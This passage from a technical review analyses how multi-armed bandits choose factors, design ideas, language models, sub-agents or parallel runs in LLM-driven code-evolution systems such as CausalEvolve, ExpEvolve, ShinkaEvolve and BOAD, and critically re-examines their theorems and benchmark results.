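The alternation has an advantage over rules that stop exploring because it keeps testing every arm. Each of the 14 arms gets at least 3.6% of the trials on average, so one that becomes useful late in the run still gets tested. A designer who wants this protection with fewer exploratory trials could shorten the random blocks as the run goes on, or use UCB1 or Thompson sampling with a small minimum share of trials for each arm.

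### What the arm actually changes

Chen and colleagues describe choosing an arm as an intervention on the factor. In causal statistics, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system respond. Running a chosen program fits this definition because the loop decides what the code contains, but density is a result of running the program, so the loop can't set it directly. Choosing an arm only sets which examples appear in the prompt, and the child's density may or may not change in response.

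CausalEvolve also doesn't mention any instruction in the prompt to raise or lower the factor. The model has to infer the direction from the examples, which differ from the parent in many other ways. It might copy C's optimisation code and ignore its layout. In the worked turn, the density-up arm would receive a reward of 0.116 for a child that scored 2.530, even if the child's density was 0.785, which is lower than the parent's.

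The loop already has code for every factor, so checking whether an arm works takes almost no extra work. But the check needs more than a comparison of the child's density with the parent's, because a higher score can guarantee a higher density by itself. A solution with 26 circles and score $s$ has a density of at least $\pi s^2/26$, so any child that scores 2.560 has a density of at least 0.792, which is higher than A's 0.791 whichever arm produced it.

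A better check compares the two directions of the same factor. In the random blocks, chance decides whether the loop pushes density up or down, so they are in effect a small randomised experiment. If the arms work, children from the density-up trials should be denser on average than those from the density-down trials. With seven trials in each direction, this comparison can only detect a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

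Pooling all the factors gives a more sensitive test. Each random trial's score is the child's value of the chosen factor, standardized by that factor's mean and standard deviation over all the random trials, then multiplied by the direction $d$. If the examples have no effect, the scores average about zero. Over 100 random trials the average has a standard error of about 0.1, so an average above 0.2 is good evidence that the arms move their factors.

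If the average is close to zero, the prompt can state the aim explicitly, for example "write a packing with a higher density than the parent". ShinkaEvolve already prints each program's performance metrics in the prompt, so a loop like this could list the factor values there too.

Even an arm that moves its factor may raise the score for some other reason. A designer could check this by giving the model the written request without the special examples, and the examples without the request, and comparing the scores.

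### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested CausalEvolve on the four tasks with three seeds each and one language model, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. They compared it with ShinkaEvolve and two partial versions of CausalEvolve. The planner-only version combines CausalPlanner with ShinkaEvolve's periodic written summary of what has worked. The COAT version uses idea factors instead of the planner. The full system has both kinds of factor.

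The table shows the mean best-so-far at the first and last checkpoints.

| Task | Steps | ShinkaEvolve | Planner only | COAT | CausalEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard | 20 | 0.495 | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.542 |
| | 100 | 0.521 | 0.567 | 0.532 | 0.568 |
| Autocorrelation | 50 | 0.723 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| | 200 | 0.737 | 0.736 | 0.783 | 0.793 |
| Circle packing | 50 | 2.342 | 2.348 | 2.183 | 2.106 |
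| | 200 | 2.479 | 2.456 | 2.456 | 2.476 |
| AIME (%) | 20 | 33.33 | 34.44 | 37.78 | 33.33 |
| | 80 | 34.44 | 36.67 | 38.89 | 38.89 |

CausalEvolve finished ahead of ShinkaEvolve on three tasks and level with it on circle packing. Its circle packing mean was lower at all four checkpoints, but its best seed did better, with 2.564 against 2.500.

Chen and colleagues report no standard deviations, but they give the mean and the best of three seeds, which is enough to estimate them. The standard deviation of three numbers is between 0.87 and 1.73 times the gap between their maximum and their mean. CausalEvolve's lead is therefore about 2.3 to 4.6 standard errors on the Hadamard task and 2.6 to 5.3 on autocorrelation. With three seeds on each side, a lead needs to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, so both leads are probably real but not certain.

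The AIME result is weaker. Chen and colleagues say the exam has 15 problems, but scores such as 36.67% suggest it has 30, the number in ShinkaEvolve's version of the task. With 30 problems, the best agents from CausalEvolve's three seeds answered 35 of 90 questions correctly and ShinkaEvolve's answered 31, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. Such scores are also noisy. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, re-evaluated agents from several automated searches ten times on AIME and found lower accuracies than the searches had reported. Their figures imply that one pass through the 30 questions has a standard deviation of almost four percentage points, nearly as large as CausalEvolve's lead.

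All four methods scored low on circle packing, with means below 2.541, the score of the simple five-by-five grid. The best planner-only seed had exactly that score at step 50 and never improved on it, so it probably found the grid and got stuck. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether pushing a factor helps once a packing is good.

The baseline's score also depends heavily on the set-up. In the later ExpEvolve experiments, Chen and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing with a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ShinkaEvolve scored 2.541, 2.591 and 2.614 across three seeds. The mean, 2.582, is about 0.10 above both systems' means in the CausalEvolve experiment.

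### What the partial versions isolate

Adding the planner to ShinkaEvolve gave a clear gain only on the Hadamard task, where the final mean rose from 0.521 to 0.567. The full system reached 0.568, so the idea factors added almost nothing there. On autocorrelation, the planner alone scored 0.736, no better than ShinkaEvolve, while COAT scored 0.783 without any planner. On AIME, the planner's gain was two more correct answers out of 90, and on circle packing, the mean was slightly lower with the planner.

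Chen and colleagues conclude that the planner mainly helps early in the run. With the planner, mean scores at the first checkpoint were higher than ShinkaEvolve's on all four tasks, but outside the Hadamard task the differences were small, at 0.007, 0.006 and one correct answer. In the other available comparison, between the full system and COAT, adding the planner coincided with higher first-checkpoint means on Hadamard and autocorrelation but lower ones on circle packing and AIME. By the end, the full system was ahead on three tasks and tied on AIME. The best single seeds on circle packing (2.568) and AIME (43.33%) came from COAT, which matters when the aim is one excellent candidate.

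None of these comparisons isolates the bandit's effect. Compared with ShinkaEvolve, the planner-only version both changes which programs serve as inspirations and uses past rewards to decide which factor to sort by. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a version that picks factors at random, so the Hadamard gain could come entirely from showing the model more varied examples.

Results from a simpler method make this explanation plausible. Gideoni and colleagues tested sequential conditioned sampling, which shows the language model earlier programs drawn at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems for the same money. In the ExpEvolve experiments, it had a higher mean than ShinkaEvolve on Hadamard, autocorrelation and circle packing when it generated 20 programs at a time, and on two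 of the three when it generated ten. The random examples may not be the only reason, because the method also lacks ShinkaEvolve's islands and edits to a single parent, but a system can evidently beat ShinkaEvolve without learning which examples to show.

The missing test would compare CausalEvolve with a version that draws the factor and the direction at random in every trial and keeps everything else the same. Half of the planner's trials already work this way, so the two versions would differ only in the exploiting blocks. If they scored equally well, a designer could keep the factors as a source of varied examples and leave out the bandit.

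## Choosing which design idea to add or remove

A design idea is visible in a program's code, so the loop can prompt for it directly. A language model can follow the instruction "set the radii by linear programming", whereas "cover more of the square" only describes a result. CausalEvolve (Chen et al.) had a language model name idea factors, estimated each one's effect on the score and used the estimates to suggest later experiments, but its bandit chose only among outcome-level factors. ExpEvolve, released seven months later, uses the ideas themselves as arms. Nobody lists these arms before the run, so the loop has to find them in its archive.

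### How ExpEvolve finds ideas

An idea factor has a name, a description of the code pattern and a set of possible values. A binary idea is either present or absent. A categorical idea has several values, such as a grid, hexagonal or random starting layout. Chen and colleagues describe a procedure with five steps:

1. A simple linear model predicts which of two programs scores higher from the ideas already known and the length of the code. The loop collects pairs that the model puts in the wrong order.
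2. A language model reads up to six of these pairs and proposes eight candidate ideas that could explain the unexpected order.
3. Separate calls to the language model label every program in the archive with its value for each candidate, or with "unknown".
4. The loop admits a candidate if the two values it compares each occur in at least five programs and their mean scores differ by at least a quarter of the archive's standard deviation. It rejects duplicates.
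5. A binary idea $z$ gives the arms ADD($z$) and REMOVE($z$). A categorical idea gives one SET arm for each value.

The procedure starts once the archive holds 15 working programs, and it pauses while the loop has 12 ideas. The loop has no known ideas in the first round, so it uses the pairs with the largest score gaps.

Suppose the only known idea on the circle task is random restarts, and programs with restarts score higher on average. Program A uses restarts and scores 2.48, while program B does not and scores 2.60, so the linear model wrongly ranks A above B. The language model compares the two programs and identifies a new idea in B, setting the radii by linear programming. Labelling then finds this idea in 9 of 24 programs, which average 2.600, while the other 15 average 2.520. The idea's score contrast is the difference, 0.080. If the archive's standard deviation is 0.06, the threshold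 is 0.015, so the loop admits the idea.

With groups of 9 and 15, an idea unrelated to the score would pass this threshold about 55% of the time, so ExpEvolve applies a second test before it creates arms. It shuffles the scores among the programs 200 times and requires the real contrast to exceed 95% of the shuffled ones. In the example, the contrast must be above about 0.05, so linear programming passes. But if all eight candidates in a round were useless and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass in about a third of rounds.

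### How the arms compete

The bandit compares at most three idea arms at a time, together with a baseline arm that adds no instruction. The idea arms are drawn from the ideas with the largest score contrasts. An arm is replaced after it has been active for six generations of 10 programs, or three generations of 20, and its record is kept in case it is used again. The bandit calculates each arm's reward by comparison with the random control group and chooses arms with the soft UCB rule described earlier.

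An ADD arm changes two parts of the prompt. It tells the language model to use the pattern, and it shows the best program in the archive followed by the best programs that have the pattern. A REMOVE arm tells the model to avoid the pattern and shows the best programs without it.

All prompts, including the random ones, contain a summary of the six ideas with the largest contrasts. This weakens the control group. If the summary causes the random programs to use linear programming too, the ADD arm's measured advantage shrinks even though the idea works.

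Random exploration takes 60% of each batch of 10 and 40% of each batch of 20, and the first idea arms can appear only after about 20 programs. Idea arms therefore get at most 72 of the 200 programs with batches of 10, and 108 with batches of 20. An even split over four arms would give each arm six trials before rotation with batches of 10, or nine with batches of 20. Much of the choosing therefore happens before the bandit acts, when the ranking by score contrast decides which three of the 24 possible arms from twelve binary ideas compete.

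### Changing course at a plateau

ExpEvolve treats the search as stuck when the best score has stayed the same, within 0.01%, for four generations of 10 or two generations of 20. It then makes several changes, which last until the score improves:

- A language model reads the eight best programs and names properties that they share, such as a hexagonal starting layout.
- A language model judges which ideas depend on those shared properties. ExpEvolve replaces ADD with REMOVE for each dependent binary idea and masks the SET arms for dependent values, which means that the bandit cannot choose them.
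- Each idea-guided slot switches to random exploration with probability 0.9 at first and 0.3 from the next generation.
- Random prompts show more varied examples, and a note in every prompt names the stalled combination and asks for alternatives.
- For two generations, the bandit ignores rewards and chooses by exploration bonus alone.

For example, "shift every second row by half a circle" makes sense only if the circles are in rows. If every top packing has rows, the loop switches from requesting programs that use the shift to requesting programs that avoid it.

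The 0.01% tolerance can be too large late in a run. At a score of 2.635, it equals about 0.00026, but the gap between AlphaEvolve's packing and the record on Packomania is only about 0.00012. The loop could therefore abandon a good layout that polishing could still improve. A designer can avoid this by setting the tolerance below the smallest gain that matters on the task.

### Why ideas can save trials

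If each of 10,000 possible programs is a separate arm, testing one gives no information about the others. But if a program's score is the sum of contributions from 12 ideas, knowing those 12 contributions is enough to predict every score.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a theorem with two bounds. Let $K$ be the number of programs, $d$ the number of dimensions that describe a program, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the evaluation noise, $\epsilon$ the accuracy and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. With the shared structure, some method finds a program within $2\epsilon$ of the best whenever the number of evaluations $T$ satisfies

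$$T \ge 2d\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

Without the structure, any method that reliably gets within $\epsilon$ of the best, whatever the programs' true scores, needs

$$T \ge (K-1)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{8\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

For 10,000 programs, 12 dimensions, $\sigma = \epsilon$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first bound is $24 \times 12.9$, or about 310 evaluations. The second is $1{,}250 \times 2.30$, or about 2,900. The gap narrows when both bounds refer to the same accuracy, because halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the first bound.

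| Assumption | Distance from the best | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 dimensions | $2\epsilon$ | 310 are enough |
| 12 dimensions | $\epsilon$ | 1,240 are enough |
| No shared structure | $\epsilon$ | At least 2,900 |
| 4,096 dimensions | $\epsilon$ | 423,000 are enough |

The proof of the first bound uses a plan that tests 12 programs, each representing one dimension alone, 26 times each. The plan averages the results to estimate the 12 contributions, predicts the score of all 10,000 programs and picks the one with the highest prediction. This schedule is fixed before any results are seen, so the saving comes entirely from the shared structure. The theorem gives no evidence that a bandit would divide the trials better.

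CausalEvolve (Chen et al.) had the same theorem with the same bounds, but it assumed a "known feature vector" for each program. In ExpEvolve, the design ideas supply that vector.

### Where the theorem's assumptions break

Ideas often interact. Linear programming finds the best radii for a given set of centres, but it can't correct badly placed centres, so its value depends on the layout idea. The theorem can cover such interactions if each combination of idea values has its own dimension, and Chen and colleagues give this as an example of how to count dimensions. Twelve binary ideas then produce $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ dimensions, as in the last row of the table, and at that size the theorem no longer shows any saving.

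Even if contributions add up, the theorem does not quite cover 12 ideas, because it requires the squares of the numbers describing a program to sum to at most 1. If each idea present counts as 1, only programs with a single idea qualify. Predicting a program with all 12 means adding 12 estimates and their errors, so the plan in the proof would need about 12 times as many evaluations, or 3,700. A better plan would put about half the ideas in each test program, in balanced combinations. Every evaluation would then inform all 12 estimates, and about 340 evaluations would be enough to get within $2\epsilon$.

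The theorem also assumes that the ideas are known at the start and fully determine a program's expected score. But ExpEvolve uses part of its budget to find them, and two programs with the same ideas can score very differently if one has a bug. The loop also can't just pick the program with the best predicted score, because a language model still has to write it. Even the most favourable figure, 310, exceeds a run's budget of 200 evaluations.

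### Learning about ideas nobody asked for

Causal bandits offer another way to share information among arms. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) gives the example of a farmer who can control only one of temperature, a soil nutrient or moisture each season. The other two vary with the weather, and the farmer records all three along with the yield, so a season spent controlling temperature also provides evidence about how moisture affects yield.

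With $N$ such factors, each either high or low, an ordinary method for finding the best arm has simple regret of order $\sqrt{N/T}$ after $T$ rounds. Lattimore and colleagues reduce this to about $\sqrt{m/T}$, ignoring logarithms, where $m$ measures how many factors rarely take one of their two values. It is 2 if every factor is high half the time, and $N$ if no factor ever varies without intervention. For 12 factors that are each high half the time, regret would be about 0.4 times as large as with the ordinary method, apart from constants. The algorithm spends the first half of its rounds observing and the second half testing the values it has rarely seen.

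ExpEvolve's random slots are similar to the farmer's uncontrolled seasons, in that one random program that happens to use both restarts and linear programming adds evidence about both ideas. But the result for the farmer's problem assumes that the factors vary independently, and in the general case the method needs to know which factors influence which. The ideas in ExpEvolve's programs do not vary independently, because groups of them are copied together from the examples in the prompts.

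Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm ignores rewards when deciding what to test, so in their simulations it does worse than a standard method when most factors rarely vary.

Later research relaxes some of these requirements. *Causal Bandits with General Causal Models and Interventions* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists methods for cases where the causal graph is unknown, although its own algorithm needs the graph. It studies soft interventions, which change how a factor responds to its causes without fixing its value. Telling a language model to use linear programming resembles a soft intervention because it makes that choice more likely but does not guarantee it. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes an agent for physical experiments that keeps several competing causal models and revises them as results arrive. ExpEvolve keeps a single list of ideas and does not model how they affect one another.

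### Ideas that always appear together

Suppose eight packing programs use both a hexagonal start and linear programming and score 2.60 on average, while eight use neither and average 2.52. Each idea then has a score contrast of 0.08, although one of them may be useless. Testing more programs of these two kinds would make the averages more precise, but only programs that use one idea without the other can show which idea matters.

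The second theorem in the ExpEvolve paper makes this precise. It compares two hypotheses. Under one, the score depends on the first idea, and under the other, it depends on the second. Each hypothesis has a different best program, which scores at least $\Delta$ higher than any other. If a search evaluates only programs that contain both ideas or neither, its expected simple regret is at least $\Delta/2$ under one of the hypotheses, however many evaluations it makes. The results look the same under both hypotheses, so the search recommends each program with the same probability under both. Since the best programs differ, its chance of recommending the right one is at most 50% under at least one hypothesis.

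As the search copies ideas from one top program to another, the top programs stop differing in whether they use those ideas, and the archive no longer shows whether the ideas matter. This is a reason to keep exploring at random. ExpEvolve's plateau rules are designed to produce programs without the shared ideas.

Another rule in ExpEvolve works against this by merging two ideas when the correlation between their labels exceeds 0.85. Merging keeps duplicates from using separate arms, but if two different ideas happen to occur together, it also removes the arms that could have distinguished their effects. A designer could first spend a few trials asking the language model for programs that use each idea without the other, and merge the ideas only if it cannot write them.

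CausalEvolve's second theorem concerns hypotheses that agree on every program in the test environment but disagree where people will use the result. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a packing checker that tolerates tiny overlaps is followed by an exact one. More exploration with the tolerant checker cannot distinguish such hypotheses, although it can separate two ideas that have so far only appeared together.

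### When a score contrast misleads

A contrast can be large even if an idea has no effect, because the archive is not a random sample of programs. Scores tend to rise during a run, and some ideas become more common at the same time. In this invented case, linear programming makes no difference:

| Programs | With linear programming | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First ten | 2, averaging 2.50 | 8, averaging 2.50 |
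| Next ten | 8, averaging 2.58 | 2, averaging 2.58 |
| All twenty | 10, averaging 2.564 | 10, averaging 2.516 |

The contrast is 0.048, entirely because of timing. The stage of the run is a confounder because it affects both the score and the chance that a program contains the idea. ExpEvolve's shuffling test does not protect against this confounding, because it moves scores between early and late programs. Shuffling scores only within each generation would protect against it.

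Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is only an association within the archive, but the instruction for a binary arm gives the language model this number as an estimated effect, labelled "ATE" (average treatment effect). A more accurate prompt would call it a difference in past scores.

Good predictions do not remove the problem. ExpEvolve's ideas correctly order 79% to 99% of program pairs, but those pairs come from the same archive as the ideas. *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery* tests language-model agents in a synthetic laboratory and reports that the best agents can predict correctly despite having recovered the wrong mechanism.

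The arm's own trials are better evidence than the contrast because the bandit decides when to request the idea. But an instruction to add linear programming may lead the model to rewrite the layout as well, in which case the reward reflects both changes. ExpEvolve already labels every new program, so a designer can check without extra labeling whether the requested idea appeared and which others changed. Comparing ADD with REMOVE for the same idea would also help, since both prompts show the best program in the archive.

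Confounding can also affect the bandit's choices. Lattimore and colleagues report that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl showed that when a hidden factor affects both the natural choice and the reward, it helps to know what would have been chosen without intervention. In a program search, the examples in the prompt could be such a factor. The model might use linear programming well without being told to if the example is clean, but avoid it if the example is tangled, in which case an instruction to add it might break the code. The ADD arm's average reward combines both cases.

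A loop could ask the model for its plan before giving the instruction and keep separate averages for the two cases. But with six trials per arm, each case would get only about three, so this is practical only in much longer runs.

### Results on mathematical tasks

Chen and colleagues tested ExpEvolve on 11 mathematical tasks with 200 evaluations per run, three seeds and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They mainly compared it with sequential conditioned sampling (SCS), the simple method it builds on, which shows the model random earlier programs. Both methods ran with batches of 10 and of 20, while ShinkaEvolve generated one program at a time. The table shows mean final scores, with arrows indicating whether higher or lower is better.

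| Task | ExpEvolve, 10 | SCS, 10 | ExpEvolve, 20 | SCS, 20 | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard matrix ↑ | 0.921 | 0.664 | 0.926 | 0.835 | 0.647 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.6354 | 2.6170 | 2.6350 | 2.6231 | 2.5820 |
| Circle packing, centres only ↑ | 2.6354 | 2.6354 | 2.6354 | 2.5516 | 2.5143 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1161 | 1.1109 | 1.1222 | 1.1161 | 1.1095 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0353 | 0.0313 | 0.0358 | 0.0336 | 0.0303 |
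| Kissing number ↑ | 526 | 413 | 582 | 582 | 462 |
| Second autocorrelation ↑ | 0.8825 | 0.8398 | 0.8825 | 0.8825 | 0.8745 |
| Minimum overlap ↓ | 0.38097 | 0.38156 | 0.38098 | 0.38107 | 0.38242 |
| First autocorrelation ↓ | 1.511 | 1.524 | 1.520 | 1.551 | 1.554 |
| Max–min distance ratio ↓ | 12.926 | 12.934 | 12.889 | 12.981 | 13.000 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.355 | 0.394 | 0.351 | 0.360 | 4.728 |

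ExpEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve on every task. Against SCS, it won ten tasks and tied one with small batches, and won nine and tied two with large ones. Three seeds are too few to show which system is better on most individual tasks. For example, ExpEvolve's lead on ordinary circle packing with small batches is about 1.2 standard errors. But ten wins and no losses would be very unlikely if ExpEvolve and SCS were equally good, so the overall advantage is probably real.

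The set-up also strongly affects the score. On the version of circle packing where the program supplies only the centres and the evaluator computes the best radii, SCS scored 2.6354 with batches of 10 and 2.5516 with batches of 20. Changing the batch size made as much difference as replacing SCS with ExpEvolve.

### How much faster ExpEvolve was

For four of the tasks, Chen and colleagues counted how many programs each system needed to reach SCS's final mean score:

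| Task | Batch | SCS | ExpEvolve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard matrix | 10 | 131 | 5 | 26.2 |
| Hadamard matrix | 20 | 186 | 10 | 18.6 |
| Minimum overlap | 10 | 144 | 13 | 11.1 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 10 | 169 | 27 | 6.3 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 20 | 199 | 52 | 3.8 |
| Sums and differences | 20 | 180 | 81 | 2.2 |
| Sums and differences | 10 | 181 | 97 | 1.9 |
| Minimum overlap | 20 | 141 | 84 | 1.7 |

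In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report a gain in sample efficiency of "up to 5.0x", but they do not explain how they obtained this figure. It is close to the median of the eight ratios in this table, 5.04, and is not the maximum.

Idea arms cannot explain the three largest ratios, because ExpEvolve reached those scores at programs 5, 10 and 13, before any idea arm could exist. Luck probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues' averaging increases the effect of luck because it includes only seeds that have already produced a working program, so an average at program 5 may come from a single seed. This averaging also explains why SCS's average best score on one autocorrelation task falls from 0.849 to 0.840 during the run, which would be impossible if every seed counted from the start. The other five ratios range from 1.7 to 6.3.

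Scores after 40 programs show a similar pattern. On the Hadamard task with small batches, ExpEvolve already led by 0.250, close to its final lead of 0.257, although idea arms could have produced at most eight of those 40 programs. On other tasks, most of the lead came later. With small batches on the kissing number problem, ExpEvolve was 46 points behind SCS after 40 programs and 113 ahead at the end. On sums and differences with large batches, its lead grew from 0.0005 to 0.0062. The ideas are more likely to have contributed to these later gains.

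The ratios include only evaluations, not the calls that find and label ideas. If one call labels a program for all eight candidates, and discovery runs after each of the first five generations of 20, labelling the whole archive for new candidates each time takes 300 calls in total. These calls add relatively little time when an evaluation takes hours, but they could outweigh the savings on tasks like these, where most evaluations have a limit of 60 seconds.

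### Results on machine-learning tasks

Chen and colleagues also added ExpEvolve to OpenRSI, an evolutionary agent for machine-learning engineering. They tested it on six tasks from the benchmark MLS-Bench, including clustering, anomaly detection and designing an evolution strategy. The versions with and without ExpEvolve started from the same 20 earlier attempts and made 50 more evaluations, with three seeds. Each generation had five slots, two for open exploration and three for idea arms. OpenRSI changes a chosen parent program, so the reward was the improvement over the best selected parent.

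The version with ExpEvolve had a higher mean final score on all six tasks, with the largest gains on anomaly detection and on designing an online bandit algorithm. In the example runs, useful changes included both adding and removing a component, which supports having REMOVE arms. The loop could find ideas in the starting attempts from the outset, so it did not have to run new evaluations to build a first archive. A designer with records from earlier runs could use them in the same way.

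### How much the bandit contributed

The earlier example of a run with 11 new bests came from the sums and differences task. In that run, idea arms had 46% of the slots and produced 55% of the new bests. If every slot had the same chance of setting a new best, idea arms would do at least this well about 39% of the time, so the difference is no evidence that they were better.

The comparison is also biased in both directions. It favours the random slots because the idea arms were absent from the first generation, and new bests are easiest to set early. But it also favours the idea arms, because idea-guided prompts show better examples than random prompts do.

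Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an ablation of the bandit. ExpEvolve adds several things to SCS together, namely the summary of ideas, an early instruction to consider different approaches, the best program as an example, the idea instructions, the plateau rules and the bandit. The closest comparison, run on four tasks, adds only a written summary of recent programs to SCS. The summary helped early in the run, but this version then fell behind ExpEvolve, which suggests that a summary alone is not enough. The comparison does not show which of the other parts made the difference.

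A direct test of the bandit would replace it with uniform random choice among the same active arms and keep the rest of ExpEvolve unchanged. With three idea arms and a baseline, uniform choice gives the best arm a quarter of the idea-guided slots. In a run with small batches, a perfect bandit could raise the number of programs guided by that arm from 18 to 72 if the same arm stayed active and best throughout. Arm rotation and the need to explore make the gain smaller.

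## Choosing which language model or parallel run gets the next trial

A loop can keep its prompt unchanged and choose which language model answers it, or which of several parallel searches gets the next call. Researchers have compared some of these selection methods with uniform choice or rotation, but they have not done so for CausalEvolve or ExpEvolve.

### Language models as arms

A search loop can use a fixed, hand-set mix of models instead of a bandit. According to Li and colleagues, AlphaEvolve sends about 80% of its calls to a fast Gemini Flash model and 20% to a larger Pro model. *ShinkaEvolve* replaces such weights with a version of UCB1 that keeps a trial count and an average reward for each model. On the circle task, it chooses among five models (Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1) over 150 generations, so an even split would give each model 30 trials. On a set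 of programming contests, it chooses among six models over 50 generations, so an even split would give each about eight.

ShinkaEvolve tested the bandit on circle packing against GPT-5-nano alone and a uniform mix of models. In the figure caption, the bandit "slightly improves" on the uniform mix, while in the text it "significantly outperforms" it. Neither description comes with final scores, a number of seeds or a significance test, so the evidence supports "slightly" at most, and a small lead on one task could be luck.

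The comparison with GPT-5-nano is even less informative about the bandit. That model is not in the pool listed for the circle task, so the mix may have done better because it contained stronger models. A more useful baseline would give every trial to the strongest model in the pool.

ShinkaEvolve notes that in an asynchronous loop, candidates from faster models reach the evaluator earlier. If the loop counts a trial only when its result arrives, a slow model keeps a large exploration bonus and gets more trials than intended. Counting each trial as soon as it is planned, as for batches, avoids this.

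Li and colleagues adopted the bandit for MadEvolve because they found that the best model changes during a run. Light models are often good enough for early exploration, while stronger ones help refine code that is already good. They report that the bandit worked better than fixed weights but give no figures with this statement.

Their selection rule is poorly suited to such a change because it averages each model's gains over the whole run, and its exploration bonus shrinks geometrically with the number of calls. Suppose a light model gained 0.02 per trial over 40 early trials, and that later trials gain 0.001 with the light model and 0.003 with a stronger one. Without an exploration bonus, the light model's average would take 340 more trials to fall to 0.003. An average over a sliding window of recent trials would reflect the change much sooner.

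A study of medical software shows how a model bandit divides its trials. Samplawski and Cobb (2026), in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, used ShinkaEvolve to write programs that convert readings from a pulse oximeter into a standard medical format. A theorem prover gave each program a score of 1 if it could verify the conversion and 0 otherwise. Thompson sampling chose among four models in ten runs of 20 generations. GPT-5 received 33.7% of the selections and produced 53.5% of the successes. The published percentages match the following counts:

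| Model | Programs | Verified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 38 | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| o4-mini | 48 | 10 | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano | 28 | 3 | 11% |

These counts allow a rough estimate of how a fixed mix of models would have performed, which Samplawski and Cobb did not test. If each model's success rate had stayed the same, uniform choice would have produced about 62 verified programs instead of 71, and using GPT-5 throughout would have produced about 113. The bandit achieved about a sixth of the possible gain over uniform choice. The small gain is unsurprising, since 20 generations split evenly give each model only five trials.

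Most of the learning also came too late to matter, because the task needs only one verified program and the first appeared in generation 5 on average. By then the average run had spent $0.18 of its eventual $0.87.

The bandit did not account for cost. GPT-5's success rate was about 1.5 times that of GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5 gives more successes per dollar only if its trials cost less than about 1.5 times as much as GPT-5-mini's. Verification was fast compared with writing the programs, so the cost of a trial depends mainly on the model.

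### Sub-agents as arms

A pool of language models is fixed before the run, but a search may also invent new arms as it goes. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *BOAD*, do this for software agents that fix reported bugs. An orchestrator, a language model that manages the work, calls specialised sub-agents, such as one that finds the faulty code. Each sub-agent is an arm. A round of the search has five steps:

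1. With probability $\theta/(\theta + m)$, a language model writes a new sub-agent, where $m$ is the number already in the archive and $\theta$ is a constant.
2. UCB scores every sub-agent, and any without a trial gets an infinite score.
3. The three with the highest scores form a team, and a language model writes an orchestrator for them.
4. The team tries to fix bugs from a set of 12.
5. Another language model judges whether each sub-agent helped, and the share of attempts in which it did so is its reward.

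With $\theta = 2$, an archive of four sub-agents has a one-in-three chance of growing in the next round, and an archive of ten has a one-in-six chance. The archive therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Xu and colleagues state that it grows with the logarithm, which is slower and would be correct if $m$ counted rounds rather than sub-agents.

The judge in step 5 is meant to keep a useless sub-agent from earning a high average by working alongside good ones, which could happen if every member received the team's success rate. After the search, teams of the two sub-agents with the highest helpfulness scores solved 20.0% of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Live, a test based on recent software bugs, compared with 15.3% for teams chosen by success rate.

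| System | Solved on SWE-bench Live |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 12.3% |
| Hand-designed sub-agents | 14.0% |
| Single agent with an optimised prompt | 16.3% |
| Sub-agents from evolutionary search | 17.0% |
| BOAD, initial archive only | 17.0% |
| BOAD | 20.0% |

BOAD's lead over the single agent is about 2.6 standard errors if the two results are independent. Its lead over evolutionary search is nine problems, or about one standard error. Xu and colleagues tested teams of one to five sub-agents on the same 300 problems, and teams of every size other than two solved less than 17%. Part of BOAD's lead may therefore come from choosing the team size that happened to do best on this test.

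The contribution of UCB is unknown, because the main ablations change the reward, the archive and the team size but never replace UCB with random choice or rotation. The search has 20 rounds with three places each. If the archive held ten sub-agents with six trials each, every exploration bonus would be about 1.0, as large as the full range of the rewards, and UCB would behave much like rotation. A smaller bonus would be reasonable, because each reward averages up to 12 attempts and so is less noisy than a single success or failure.

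### Parallel runs as arms

Two runs with the same settings can end with very different scores. Xing and colleagues describe a circle-packing run in which the model first wrote a numerical optimiser at generation 13, immediately raising the score from 0.56 to 0.84 of AlphaEvolve's result. Another run kept adjusting hand-written layouts until generation 438. On a different task, the runs that used numerical optimisers were the ones that got stuck. A designer therefore cannot easily predict which early programs will lead to high scores.

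Xing and colleagues' allocator, BaSE, hedges against a bad start by dividing 512 model calls among ten trajectories:

1. Start each trajectory with one call.
2. Let a bandit rule choose a trajectory.
3. Build a prompt from that trajectory's own history, call the model and evaluate the result.
4. Give the trajectory a reward equal to the score, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.
5. Return the best candidate from any trajectory.

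Xing and colleagues tried the bandit rules UCB, Thompson sampling and EXP3.P (a variant of EXP3). They compared them with random choice and rotation over the same kind of pool, and with four searches that spend the whole budget on a single run. These four were greedy search, which always changes the best program so far, and the island systems OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

The comparison covers circle packing and two other geometric tasks. The MinMaxDist task is to place 16 points in the plane so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the largest. The Heilbronn task is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The language models are Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows scores with standard errors for the eight combinations of model and task, using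 the best of the three island systems in each row.

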